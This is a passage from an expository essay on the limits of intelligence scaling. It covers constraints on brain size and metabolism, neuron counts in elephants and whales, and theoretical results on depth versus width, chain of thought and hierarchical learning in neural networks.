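Hofman derives an upper limit on brain size from the growth of white matter, which makes the cortex grow faster than the brain as a whole. The rest of the brain, including the cerebellum and the brainstem, has to fit in the remaining space. When Hofman extends the primate trend to larger brains, this space grows at first, peaks at a brain volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, and then shrinks. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, the cortex would fill the entire brain. Hofman takes 3,500 cubic centimetres, roughly two and a half times the human volume, as the point of maximum processing capacity.

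That last step is the weakest, because Hofman's curve measures the volume of the structures below the cortex, not what the brain can compute. If Suzuki and colleagues are right that these structures select among the cortex's outputs, having less of them would be a real handicap, but nobody has a formula for how large. Hofman also cites an older model by Prothero and Sundsten of the openings through which fibres enter and leave the folds of the cortex. In this model, the total area of the openings peaks at a brain volume of 2,800 cubic centimetres, because the folds get narrower as the brain grows.

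Cochrane and colleagues use a different method and arrive at a similar size. They calculate how much memory a brain can compare with incoming signals in a given time, for different fibre speeds and numbers of links. The optimum is a brain of about twice the present volume, and the human brain performs 20 to 30 percent below that optimum. The peak is very flat, so errors in the inputs shouldn't move it much. Some of the inputs are certainly rough. Cochrane and colleagues describe the brain as about 10 centimetres across, but a sphere of that size has a volume of only about 520 cubic centimetres, well under half that of a real human brain.

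Both models assume that the brain's design stays the same. Hofman says so explicitly and allows that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve. No living primate has a brain larger than ours, so the most important part of the curve is extrapolated. Hofman's absolute bound applies to a primate brain that keeps growing in the primate way, and brains outside the primates have already passed some of these thresholds. An elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's, and published weights for the sperm whale's brain range from almost 8 to about 10 kilograms, which is close to Hofman's bound or beyond it.

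In their models, Cochrane and colleagues also equate intelligence with processing capacity, the number of memories a system can compare per second. They deliberately leave out whether the system uses clever methods. A hierarchy is one such method because it avoids comparing each input with every memory, so a brain could in principle benefit from a better hierarchy without any increase in capacity as they define it.

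If the two estimates are right, though, they weaken the simple version of premise 2. If wiring becomes prohibitive only at twice our size or more, it wasn't an absolute barrier when human brains stopped growing. Cochrane and colleagues note that Neanderthals had brain cavities up to 20 percent larger than ours, so a somewhat larger brain was biologically possible. The models instead suggest a poor return on further growth. Reaching Cochrane and colleagues' optimum would mean doubling the brain to raise its capacity by 25 to 43 percent. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin likewise told Scientific American that he expected diminishing returns and doubted that there was any hard limit.

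### Heat, blood and food

A human brain turns all the energy it uses into heat, about 15 watts according to Hofman and 50 according to Cochrane and colleagues, and blood has to carry that heat away. In Cochrane and colleagues' model, the heart could pump enough blood for a much larger brain with hardly any rise in blood pressure, but the vessels would take up a larger share of the brain. They fill about 7 percent of it now, and that share doubles whenever the brain's diameter doubles, so after three doublings they would occupy about half.

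Three doublings of the brain's diameter would multiply its volume by 512, and Cochrane and colleagues put the resulting limit at about 250 times the present volume of processing tissue. Hofman cites them for the view that heat and metabolism alone wouldn't constrain the brain until it reached at least ten times its present size, but Cochrane and colleagues wrote ten times its present diameter, which is a thousand times the volume. Hofman doesn't consider the birth canal a serious constraint either, since a baby's brain can do more of its growing after birth.

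Getting enough food could be a much tighter limit. The brain uses 3 to 4 percent of the body's resting energy in most mammals, about 8 percent in monkeys and apes, and 20 to 25 percent in adult humans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In newborn babies the figure is about 87 percent (Scientific American gives 65). *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* argues that each neuron uses about the same amount of energy in every species, so a brain's energy use depends on its number of neurons, not its volume. A human brain uses so much energy because it has about ten times as many neurons as a rodent brain of the same size would have.

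In 2012 Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argued that primates face a choice between a large body and a large number of neurons. In their model, the energy an animal can gather in an hour rises with its body mass to the power 0.526. The energy its body needs rises faster, following the usual rule of mass to the power 0.75. An ape of twice the mass would therefore have to feed for about 17 percent longer each day, even with no extra neurons. Because feeding time is limited, a large ape can't get enough energy from an ape's diet to support a brain like ours.

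*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* disputes the first of those exponents, which comes from ten species of non-human primate that live mostly on fruit and other plants. Early humans probably ate more meat and fat, and an animal that gets more calories from an hour of foraging can support more neurons without feeding for longer.

The metabolic argument doesn't really contradict Hofman. He asks whether a body could deliver enough blood to a much larger brain, while Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel ask whether the animal could find enough to eat. It could easily be true that the heart would cope but the animal would starve. If the number of neurons doubled and nothing else changed, a brain that uses 20 percent of the body's energy would use a third of a larger total. If Cochrane and colleagues are right, its capacity would rise by less than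 half. Natural selection might therefore stop well short of any physical limit. A machine's owner could still decide that the same gain in capacity was worth the extra energy.

### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people but not greater ability, so size alone is not enough. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times as many as in a human brain. But 97.5 percent were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has twice the volume of the human cortex but only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* describes elephants as having good long-term memory but being worse than chimpanzees at using tools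 and recognising themselves in a mirror.

The elephant fits the view that the number of cortical neurons matters, rather than brain volume. In most mammals, neurons are larger and sparser in bigger brains, while in primates they stay small and close together. Scientific American reports that a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person.

Whales are a harder case because their neuron counts disagree. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) studied ten long-finned pilot whales with brains weighing between 3.1 and 4.6 kilograms. They counted neurons in small samples from across the cortex, about 200 per animal, and scaled the result up to the whole cortex. The average was 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice their figure for humans. They concluded that the number of cortical neurons can't explain why people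 are more capable.

In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) used a different method to count neurons in another species. They cut up the whole right half of a minke whale's brain, ground each block in detergent until only the cell nuclei remained, suspended in liquid, and counted the nuclei marked by a neuron-specific antibody. They estimated that the cortex had 3.2 billion neurons, whereas an earlier study that counted samples under the microscope had estimated 12.8 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies took too few samples, and they predict about 3 billion neurons for the pilot whale, less than a tenth of Mortensen and colleagues' result.

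The lower figures look more plausible. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues had only one whale, but they found roughly as many non-neuronal cells as the earlier minke study did, so their method doesn't seem to lose cells in general. Their result also fits the pattern in other hoofed animals and their relatives, the group that includes whales. However, nobody appears to have used the method on a pilot whale. Even the human neuron count, usually given as 16 billion, is uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

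Brain size alone doesn't predict intelligence, whichever count is right. If the whale has 3 billion cortical neurons, it has a fifth as many as we do in a brain more than twice as heavy. If it has 37 billion, it has more than we do, so the number of neurons isn't enough either, and their arrangement must matter a great deal. The whale's brain may also be large for reasons unrelated to thinking. One hypothesis is that it grew to produce heat when the oceans cooled.

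Kurzweil's argument, which is based on the number of pattern recognisers rather than brain volume, is compatible with the low figure but hard to reconcile with the high one. Even if the low figure is right, more neurons need not mean more recognisers. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but most of them are in a part of the brain that does something else.

### Limits that would face any wired system

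Several of these limits exist only because brains are living tissue. A machine doesn't have to be born, find food or supply each component with blood, and engineers can give it as much power as a data centre can deliver. Most nerve fibres carry signals at between 1 and 10 metres per second, and a synapse takes about 2 milliseconds, because both depend on the movement of ions and chemicals. Fibres can't shrink much further either. Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that below a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, a fibre has so few ion channels, the tiny valves that produce its signals, that a single channel opening by chance can set off a false signal. Evolution also has to work with existing parts, whereas engineers can start again with different ones.

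Other limits come from geometry and physics. Connecting each of $U$ units to all the others takes $U(U-1)$ links, whether the units are neurons or processors. Wires take up space in any material and signals take time to travel, so large computers also have a wiring problem. Laughlin sees the same trade-off between information, noise and energy in computer chips, where very small transistors also become unreliable.

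Better materials can still raise these limits substantially. In Wen and Chklovskii's formula, the delay grows with the square root of the number of units and falls in proportion to signal speed. With signals a thousand times faster, a system wired on the same plan could have a million times as many units as the brain before its delays became as long.

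## Problems that cannot be solved without more steps in sequence

Premise 3 is that a larger and deeper hierarchy would solve harder problems, but problems are hard for different reasons. Keeping track of a thousand swaps in a shell game takes many steps, although each step is easy. Naming every capital city takes very few steps but a lot of storage. Nobody can work out by thought alone which of two untested drugs is better, because the answer depends on data nobody has collected. Making a school's timetable can require searching through more combinations than any computer could try.

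Extra width lets a system store more patterns, while extra depth lets it perform more steps in sequence, which some problems require.

### Folding a line in half

Mathematicians have proved that depth can save an enormous number of units. One of the simplest proofs uses a function shaped like a tent. Between 0 and 1, it rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } 0 \le x \le \tfrac12 \\ 2(1-x) & \text{if } \tfrac12 < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

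Two units are enough to compute it. If $r$ is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, then $f(x) = 2r(x) - 4r(x-\tfrac12)$. The first unit produces the rising line, and the second bends it downwards from the midpoint.

When $f$ is applied to its own output, $f(f(x))$ traces a complete tent as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, because $f(x)$ takes every value from 0 to 1 over that interval. It traces another as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. Two applications therefore give four straight pieces, three give eight, and $k$ give $2^k$. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015) shows that this is a general difference between depth and width. Feeding one function into another can multiply their numbers of pieces, while adding their outputs can only add those numbers.

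Twenty applications take 40 units in 20 layers and produce a line with $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, pieces. Each unit in a network with a single hidden layer can bend the line at only one point. The line has 1,048,575 bends, so such a network needs at least that many units.

Most of the saving comes from the first few extra layers, however. A layer of $2^j$ units can do $j$ folds at once, which gives these totals for the same 20 folds:

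| Layers | Units per layer | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |

A second layer reduces the total from a million units to about two thousand, and going from ten layers to twenty saves nothing.

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proves a more general result. For every whole number $k$, there is a function that a network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units computes exactly, but that no network with $k$ layers can approximate unless it has more than $2^k$ units. For small $k$, this doesn't show that depth saves units. At $k=10$ the deep network has 3,012 units, while the shallow one is only guaranteed to need more than 1,024. At $k=20$ the deep network has 24,012 units and the shallow one needs more than a million.

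These functions may not be typical of useful tasks. After 20 folds the line is so steep that changing the input by a millionth can change the output from 0 to 1, whereas a picture of a cat still shows a cat if one pixel gets slightly brighter. Telgarsky himself calls the number of such functions modest. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) adds that the advantage of depth disappears if one measures a network's complexity by the size of its weights instead of the number of its units. By that measure, the complexity of the folded line grows exponentially with the number of folds, however many layers the network has.

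Depth also helps much less with facts that follow no rule. Telgarsky considers points with random yes-or-no labels. Once the points outnumber a network's parameters by a large enough factor, the network will almost certainly mislabel at least a quarter of them. The factor in his formula grows with the number of layers, but much more slowly than exponentially. A list of capital cities is similar, since knowing the capital of France doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Peru.

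### Following five cups

The shell game is a more natural example. Someone makes 1,000 swaps, each between two of five cups, and the player has to say where each cup ended up. The obvious method is to update the positions after every swap, which takes 1,000 steps in a row.

A machine with many parallel units can do it in ten. First it combines the swaps in neighbouring pairs, so that each pair becomes one rearrangement of the cups, and 1,000 moves become 500. Then it combines those 500 in pairs, and continues until only one rearrangement is left:

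$$1{,}000 \to 500 \to 250 \to 125 \to 63 \to 32 \to 16 \to 8 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1$$

Five cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a table with 14,400 entries covers every combination of two rearrangements. The total work is about the same as before, at 999 combinations, but the longest chain is a hundred times shorter. A million swaps would take 20 rounds. The number of rounds keeps growing with the number of swaps, but only logarithmically.

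A transformer's number of layers doesn't grow with its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, worked out what this means by comparing transformers with threshold circuits, which consist of gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. Attention mostly adds up contributions from different positions in the text, and a threshold circuit can do such sums in a fixed number of stages. Each layer of a transformer therefore corresponds to a fixed number of stages, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a million. (The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is generous to real machines, whose precision doesn't grow at all.)

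TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These problems are highly parallel. A transformer that answers immediately can't solve any problem outside TC⁰ for inputs of every length, and the cup problem is outside it if standard conjectures hold.

Making the transformer wider doesn't change this. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows as the square, the cube or any other fixed power of the input's length. Only a faster increase in width could help. In the extreme case, the network could store the answer to every possible game, but there are $10^{1000}$ different games of 1,000 swaps, because each swap of two of the five cups can be made in ten ways.

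The same paper proves that depth growing with the logarithm of the input's length is enough for the cup problem and for deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. The transformer first finds which points are one street apart, then which are at most two apart, then four, then eight, so a network of 1,000 points takes ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers could handle 128 points and 80 layers 2.1 billion. But for $n$ points their design needs $n^3$ blank positions to work in, or about two million for 128 points and $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. Width, rather than depth, would limit the machine long before it could handle 2.1 billion points. A simple program that follows the streets one after another does far less work in total but takes more steps in sequence.

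Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether networks can learn to use depth this way. Their task was a close relative of the cup problem, in which each move is one of the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences and recorded how many moves each network could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. One set of networks had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had six layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For a sequence of $n$ moves, the required depth $d$ and width $w$ followed

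$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad n = 7.2\log_2 w - 41.7$$

Twice as many moves therefore took about five more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer network let it follow only about seven more moves. For 1,000 moves, the depth formula gives 32 layers and the width formula gives a width of more than $10^{43}$. The exact width is not meaningful, because it is extrapolated very far from only four widths. But the theory predicts the difference between the two formulas, and that difference is strong evidence for depth over width.

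### What nobody has proved

Telgarsky's results are theorems, but the limits on transformers depend partly on conjectures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain the conjecture behind the cup problem in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. In 1986 Barrington proved that combining rearrangements of five items is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. This class contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a number of stages that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, is that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If the two classes were the same, some fixed number of layers would be enough for any number of swaps.

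Other limits depend on similar beliefs. Merrill and Sabharwal write that a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve systems of linear equations if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of the input's length. They also list planning and SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a set of conditions. The limit on SAT holds if TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. They point out that all these limits apply to exact answers to sufficiently large problems, so a transformer could still solve small ones.

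### Problems with no known shortcut

The cup problem has a shortcut because a machine can combine swaps before it knows where the cups are. Some problems don't seem to have such a shortcut. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight simple rules determine each cell's state in the next row from its present state and those of its two neighbours. No known general method finds a cell's state in row 1,000 much faster than calculating the rows in order.

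A machine can save some steps by using more storage. A cell's state ten rows later depends on 21 cells in the present row, so with a table of $2^{21}$ (about two million) entries, the machine can jump ten rows at a time and needs 100 steps instead of 1,000. Jumping 20 rows at a time would take a table of about two trillion entries and only reduce the steps to 50.

Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no network of practical width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that P contains such problems, but nobody has proved it. If it does, Rule 110 is one of them, and so is predicting the exact motion of many colliding particles, because an arrangement of billiard balls can imitate any computer. The serial scaling hypothesis is that many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning and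 planning, are also inherently serial, and that adding parallel computation will not be enough to solve them.

The mathematics supports the first half of this claim better than the second. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in its worst cases even though a parallel method handles most cases that arise in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Their argument about mathematics uses school word problems, in which each quantity depends on earlier ones. Such a chain could be any length, but the usual test problems take fewer than ten steps, so a theorem about very long chains has little bearing on them.

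Hawkins's extra levels therefore have limited use. A few dozen layers can handle long inputs for problems like the cups, and a few more allow much longer ones. But for problems like Rule 110, any fixed number of layers soon becomes too few as the number of steps grows, because 200 layers allow only about twice as many steps as 100. A system that can use its layers repeatedly doesn't have this limit.

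### Writing the steps down

A language model can reuse its layers by writing out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. It produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs all its layers again on the longer text. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before its answer has run up to 80,000 layers in sequence. If it writes down the positions of the cups after each swap, each run of the network has to work out only one swap.

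Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate any logic circuit with $T$ gates by writing about $T$ tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, and attention then retrieves the two values that the next gate needs. With enough tokens, such a transformer can solve any problem in P.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Networks that wrote out the intermediate arrangements solved the task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20 percent, no better than guessing one of five numbers. In a third version, they gave the network the intermediate results as extra training targets but didn't let it read them back. It didn't solve the task well either, so the written steps did more than provide extra information about how the task works. An easier task was finding the remainder when a sum is divided by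 7, which a parallel machine can do quickly. Shallow networks handled sums of reasonable length without reading any steps back.

A chain of written tokens has to be long enough to help. For the cups, ten extra rounds inside the network are enough for 1,000 swaps, but ten written tokens add almost nothing. If each token has two possible values, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten, and a wide network could check all of them at once. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length gives little extra power, while one that grows in proportion to the length gives much more on sequential problems. In these cases, adding layers is a more efficient way to get serial steps than writing more tokens.

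Liu and colleagues cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck that compare steps in sequence with steps in parallel on mathematics tests. With the same total number of tokens, a single long chain of reasoning consistently did better than many short chains followed by a majority vote. This fits the serial scaling hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a longer chain also gives the model a chance to notice a mistake and try another approach.

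### Running the same layers again

A network can also repeat its layers before it writes anything, as the brain does when signals go round the same circuits. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two layers that read the input, a block of four that it can repeat, and two that produce the output. With 32 repetitions, the signal passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight.

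Repeating the block passes on more information than writing a token. This model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 65,536, so a token carries at most 16 bits, while each repetition passes on 5,280 numbers for every position in the text. However, the model can look back at any written step later.

On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, the model got nothing right with one repetition and between 35 and 42 percent with 32, depending on how strictly the answers had to match. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of repetition, because the model was trained with about 32 repetitions on average and never learned to work with only one. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that used the block only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, that version scored about 2 percent on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 9 to 10 percent at the same stage. That comparison is fairer, but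 the looped model still did far more computation for each token. Training it took nearly as much computation as training a conventional model with 32 billion parameters would have.

Repetition helped much less with recalling facts. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the looped model scored 81 percent at that stage and the single-pass version 73 percent. On another set of science questions, the fully trained looped model's score rose from 38 to 49 percent when the researchers supplied a relevant fact with each question. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the looped model had less capacity to memorise facts but could reason about facts it was given. Repeating a block adds steps but no parameters in which to store facts.

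Later work has found much the same. *Looped World Models* (2026) reports that Ouro, a looped model that went through the full training of a modern language model, made two to three times better use of its parameters. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a comparison in which looped networks did about as well on reasoning as ordinary networks with the same number of layers in sequence, but much worse on memorisation. It also cites a 2026 finding that more looping at a given depth makes the result worse when engineers can choose the best model size and amount of data. Looping is therefore a good way to get more from a limited number of parameters, but separate layers are better when there is room for the extra parameters they need.

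*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each extra loop is another full pass through the block, so the delay before each token grows with the number of loops. In the standard design, the memory for intermediate results grows too. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that the gains from additional loops are unreliable.

Some processes that look serial add hardly any depth. A diffusion model creates an image by removing noise in many passes, but each pass only refines the same answer. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network is well trained and has a fixed depth, and the output doesn't grow more complex, the model can't solve problems outside TC⁰ even with unlimited passes.

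### Search and chaos

Neither size nor depth helps much with exhaustive search. Suppose a machine has to set $n$ yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, and its only method is to try every combination. There are $2^n$ combinations, so each additional variable doubles the work. A machine a million times larger can try a million times as many in the same time, and

$$\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.9$$

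so it can handle about 20 more variables. If the smaller machine could manage 60, the larger one could manage 80. Extra layers don't help, because the machine can try all the combinations in parallel and the only problem is that there are so many.

But hardly anyone searches this way. When a program for solving such problems finds that a few settings conflict, it records the conflict and never again tries any combination that contains it. Engineers use these programs to check chip designs with many thousands of variables, which would be hopeless if the program had to try every combination. The worst cases still take too long to solve, but many practical problems have a structure that a good method can exploit.

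Pattern recognition can provide such a method. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead means considering $30^{10}$ sequences, about 590 trillion. A player who can recognise the three moves worth considering at each turn has to examine only 59,049, ten billion times fewer. Without that ability, a machine a million times larger could look only about four moves further ahead. Programs that combine tree search with a trained network have beaten the best human players at several board games. If a larger hierarchy recognises promising moves more reliably, it could therefore help with search far more than its size alone would suggest. It would help much less against a good cipher, because cryptographers design ciphers to leave no patterns that could guide a search.

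Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small errors in measuring their current state grow exponentially. Each application of the tent function, for example, doubles the distance between two nearby inputs until they end up on opposite sides of the fold. If the starting value is known only to within a millionth, the result after about 20 applications could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A network with 20 layers can compute the folds perfectly and still not predict the result. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely would make only about 20 more applications predictable.

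The weather is similar. If forecasting errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by about 20 days. In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as individual storm clouds grow faster. More computing power would help only until the measurements became the main source of error. Hawkins and Blakeslee's continent-wide memory for weather would face this limit in predicting rain on a particular afternoon next month. It would be better suited to their own example, El Niño, a slow warming of the Pacific that forecasters can often predict months ahead because it doesn't depend on the details of each day's weather.

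## How many levels there are to learn

El Niño is a pattern above the level of individual storms, so a higher level of a hierarchy could capture it. Extra levels are useful only if the data contain such higher-level patterns and enough examples to learn them. If a subject has only ten levels of structure, or if learning the eleventh would take more examples than anyone can collect, a machine with a hundred levels would gain little from most of them.

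### Why complex things come in levels

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that complex systems tend to be nested because systems made of stable parts form much faster than others. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts and whose customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus answers, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so a call costs him only a few parts. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. (A full count of the parts each man has to add gives about 2,000.)

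Random processes can build things in the same way if the intermediate forms last long enough to combine. On this view, most complex systems we see are nested because other kinds rarely had time to form.

Simon also argued that many nested systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the parts of a unit affect each other strongly but other units only weakly. His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms have fairly good walls and are divided by thin partitions into cubicles. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms can still differ. One thermometer per room is then enough to predict how the building's temperature will change. Similarly, each level of a learner's hierarchy can pass up a summary instead of every detail.

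The number of levels grows slowly with the size of a system. If each unit consists of ten smaller ones, a system of a thousand elements has three levels and a system of a billion has nine. If each consists of two, the same systems have about ten and thirty levels. Many familiar structures are fairly shallow. Simon divides a book into chapters, sections, paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, and he calls a diamond a very flat hierarchy because a single crystal can contain any number of atoms.

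### Functions made of small functions

Nested structure can greatly reduce the size of the network that a task requires. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, studied compositional functions, which are functions built out of other functions. One of their examples takes eight numbers and combines them in pairs:

$$f = g_7\big(g_5(g_1(x_1,x_2),\,g_2(x_3,x_4)),\; g_6(g_3(x_5,x_6),\,g_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

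Each of the seven small functions has only two inputs. Let $n$ be the total number of inputs, $\epsilon$ the largest error allowed, and $r$ a measure of smoothness (the number of times one can differentiate the function). Apart from constant factors, the number of units needed is

$$\text{shallow: } \epsilon^{-n/r} \qquad\qquad \text{deep: } (n-1)\,\epsilon^{-2/r}$$

For eight inputs, an error of 0.01 and $r=2$, that comes to 100 million units for a network with one hidden layer and 700 for a deep one. For 16 inputs, the figures are $10^{16}$ and 1,500. The deep network doesn't have to match the function's tree exactly, as long as it contains that tree.

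The figure for shallow networks is what they need to handle every function of that smoothness, including functions with no nested structure. It doesn't prove that every nested function requires as much, although the depth theorems in the previous section give particular examples that do.

Compositional structure is also extremely common. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a deep network of manageable size can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. These functions include good ciphers, which nobody can learn from examples. So a suitable network can exist even if no realistic amount of training would find it, and its existence doesn't determine how many examples are needed.

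### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied that question using artificial data with a known number of levels. In their Random Hierarchy Model, a class label produces a few high-level features, each of those produces a few lower-level features, and so on down to the input. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that uses the model, illustrates this with a photograph of a snow leopard, which can be broken down into features and then smaller features.

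| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $n_c$ | number of classes | 8 |
| $L$ | number of levels | 3 |
| $m$ | number of rules for each class or feature | 8 |
| $s$ | number of features each rule produces | 2 |
| $v$ | number of different features at each level | 8 |

The researchers draw the rules at random and keep them fixed. In the example, each of the eight labels has eight rules, and each rule replaces the label with a pair of features. To make one input, a program picks a label, replaces it using one of its eight rules, then does the same to the two resulting features and then to the next four. This produces a row of $s^L = 8$ bottom-level features. Pairs that can come from the same symbol are synonyms, and no pair can come from two different symbols. The network receives only the row and its label, and must learn to predict the label of a new row.

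Three levels involve 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices among eight rules, so there are $8^7$ inputs for each class and $8^8$, or about 17 million, in total. In general, for an input of length $d = s^L$, the total is

$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

A deep network needs far fewer examples than that, about

$$P^* \approx n_c\, m^L$$

| Levels | Input length | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
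|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 17 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | $7.9\times10^{28}$ | 262,144 |

Each additional level multiplies the number of examples needed by $m$, which is eight here. A shallow network needs a substantial share of all possible inputs, whose number grows exponentially with the input's length.

### Why another level takes eight times the data

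The features between the label and the bottom row aren't in the training data. To reconstruct them, the network has to identify which pairs in the bottom row are synonyms. Replacing one synonym with another doesn't change the label, so two synonyms occur equally often within any given class, while pairs that aren't synonyms usually don't. With enough examples to measure these frequencies, the network can use them to group the synonyms.

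With three levels, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 routes from a label down to the pair at a given position. The position can hold 64 different pairs, so each pair has eight routes on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8. The network has to detect this variation, which is 35 percent of the average.

A limited sample also produces variation by chance. Eight classes and 64 pairs make 512 combinations, so in 4,096 examples each combination occurs about eight times at a given position. Chance makes these counts vary by about 2.8, again 35 percent, which is just small enough for the real differences to show.

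With four levels there are 4,096 routes, or 64 per pair. The real variation is then about $\sqrt{64}$, or 8, only 12.5 percent of the average. To reduce the chance variation to 12.5 percent as well, the network has to see each combination 64 times, which takes 64 × 512 = 32,768 examples. In symbols, the two kinds of variation are equal when

$$\sqrt{\frac{mv}{m^L}} = \sqrt{\frac{n_c\,mv}{P}}, \quad\text{so}\quad P = n_c\,m^L$$

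The vocabulary size $v$ cancels out.

### Tests on trained networks

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small detectors at every position, with one more layer than the data had levels. They counted a task as learned once the error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of examples needed followed $n_c m^L$ closely for different values of $m$ and $L$. Deep networks without the convolutional design gave similar results.

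The trained networks had also learned the hidden levels. Swapping synonyms at the bottom hardly changed activity in the second layer or above, and swapping them one level up hardly changed activity in the third layer or above. The networks learned all the levels at the same number of examples, rather than one after another, as Kurzweil expected.

The evidence on shallow networks is more limited. Cagnetta and colleagues tested them only on two-level data with four input features, and the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that, under mild conditions, a deep network trained one layer at a time can learn the model from roughly $m^L$ examples. It is still a conjecture that shallow networks need exponentially more.

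In another experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the same number of levels but chose the rules so that every pair was equally common in every class. A single pair therefore no longer gave any clue to the label. Deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90 percent of all possible inputs.

Simon's example of a safe shows why such clues matter. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each has $10^{20}$ combinations, so a burglar would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. A hierarchy can learn a nested task when the lower levels give similar clues that each part is correct, but nesting alone doesn't guarantee those clues.

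### Text and images

Language models learn by predicting the next token instead of a label. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, applied the Random Hierarchy Model to this kind of training. Neighbouring tokens share a parent one level up, while distant tokens may share only an ancestor near the top, so they are more weakly correlated. A network can detect only the correlations between nearby tokens in a small data set, but more data let it detect longer-range ones and so learn higher levels. In tests with three-level data, the loss of small transformers fell in steps as the data grew, with each step matching a larger part of the tree. Networks trained this way learn the levels in order, as Kurzweil expected.

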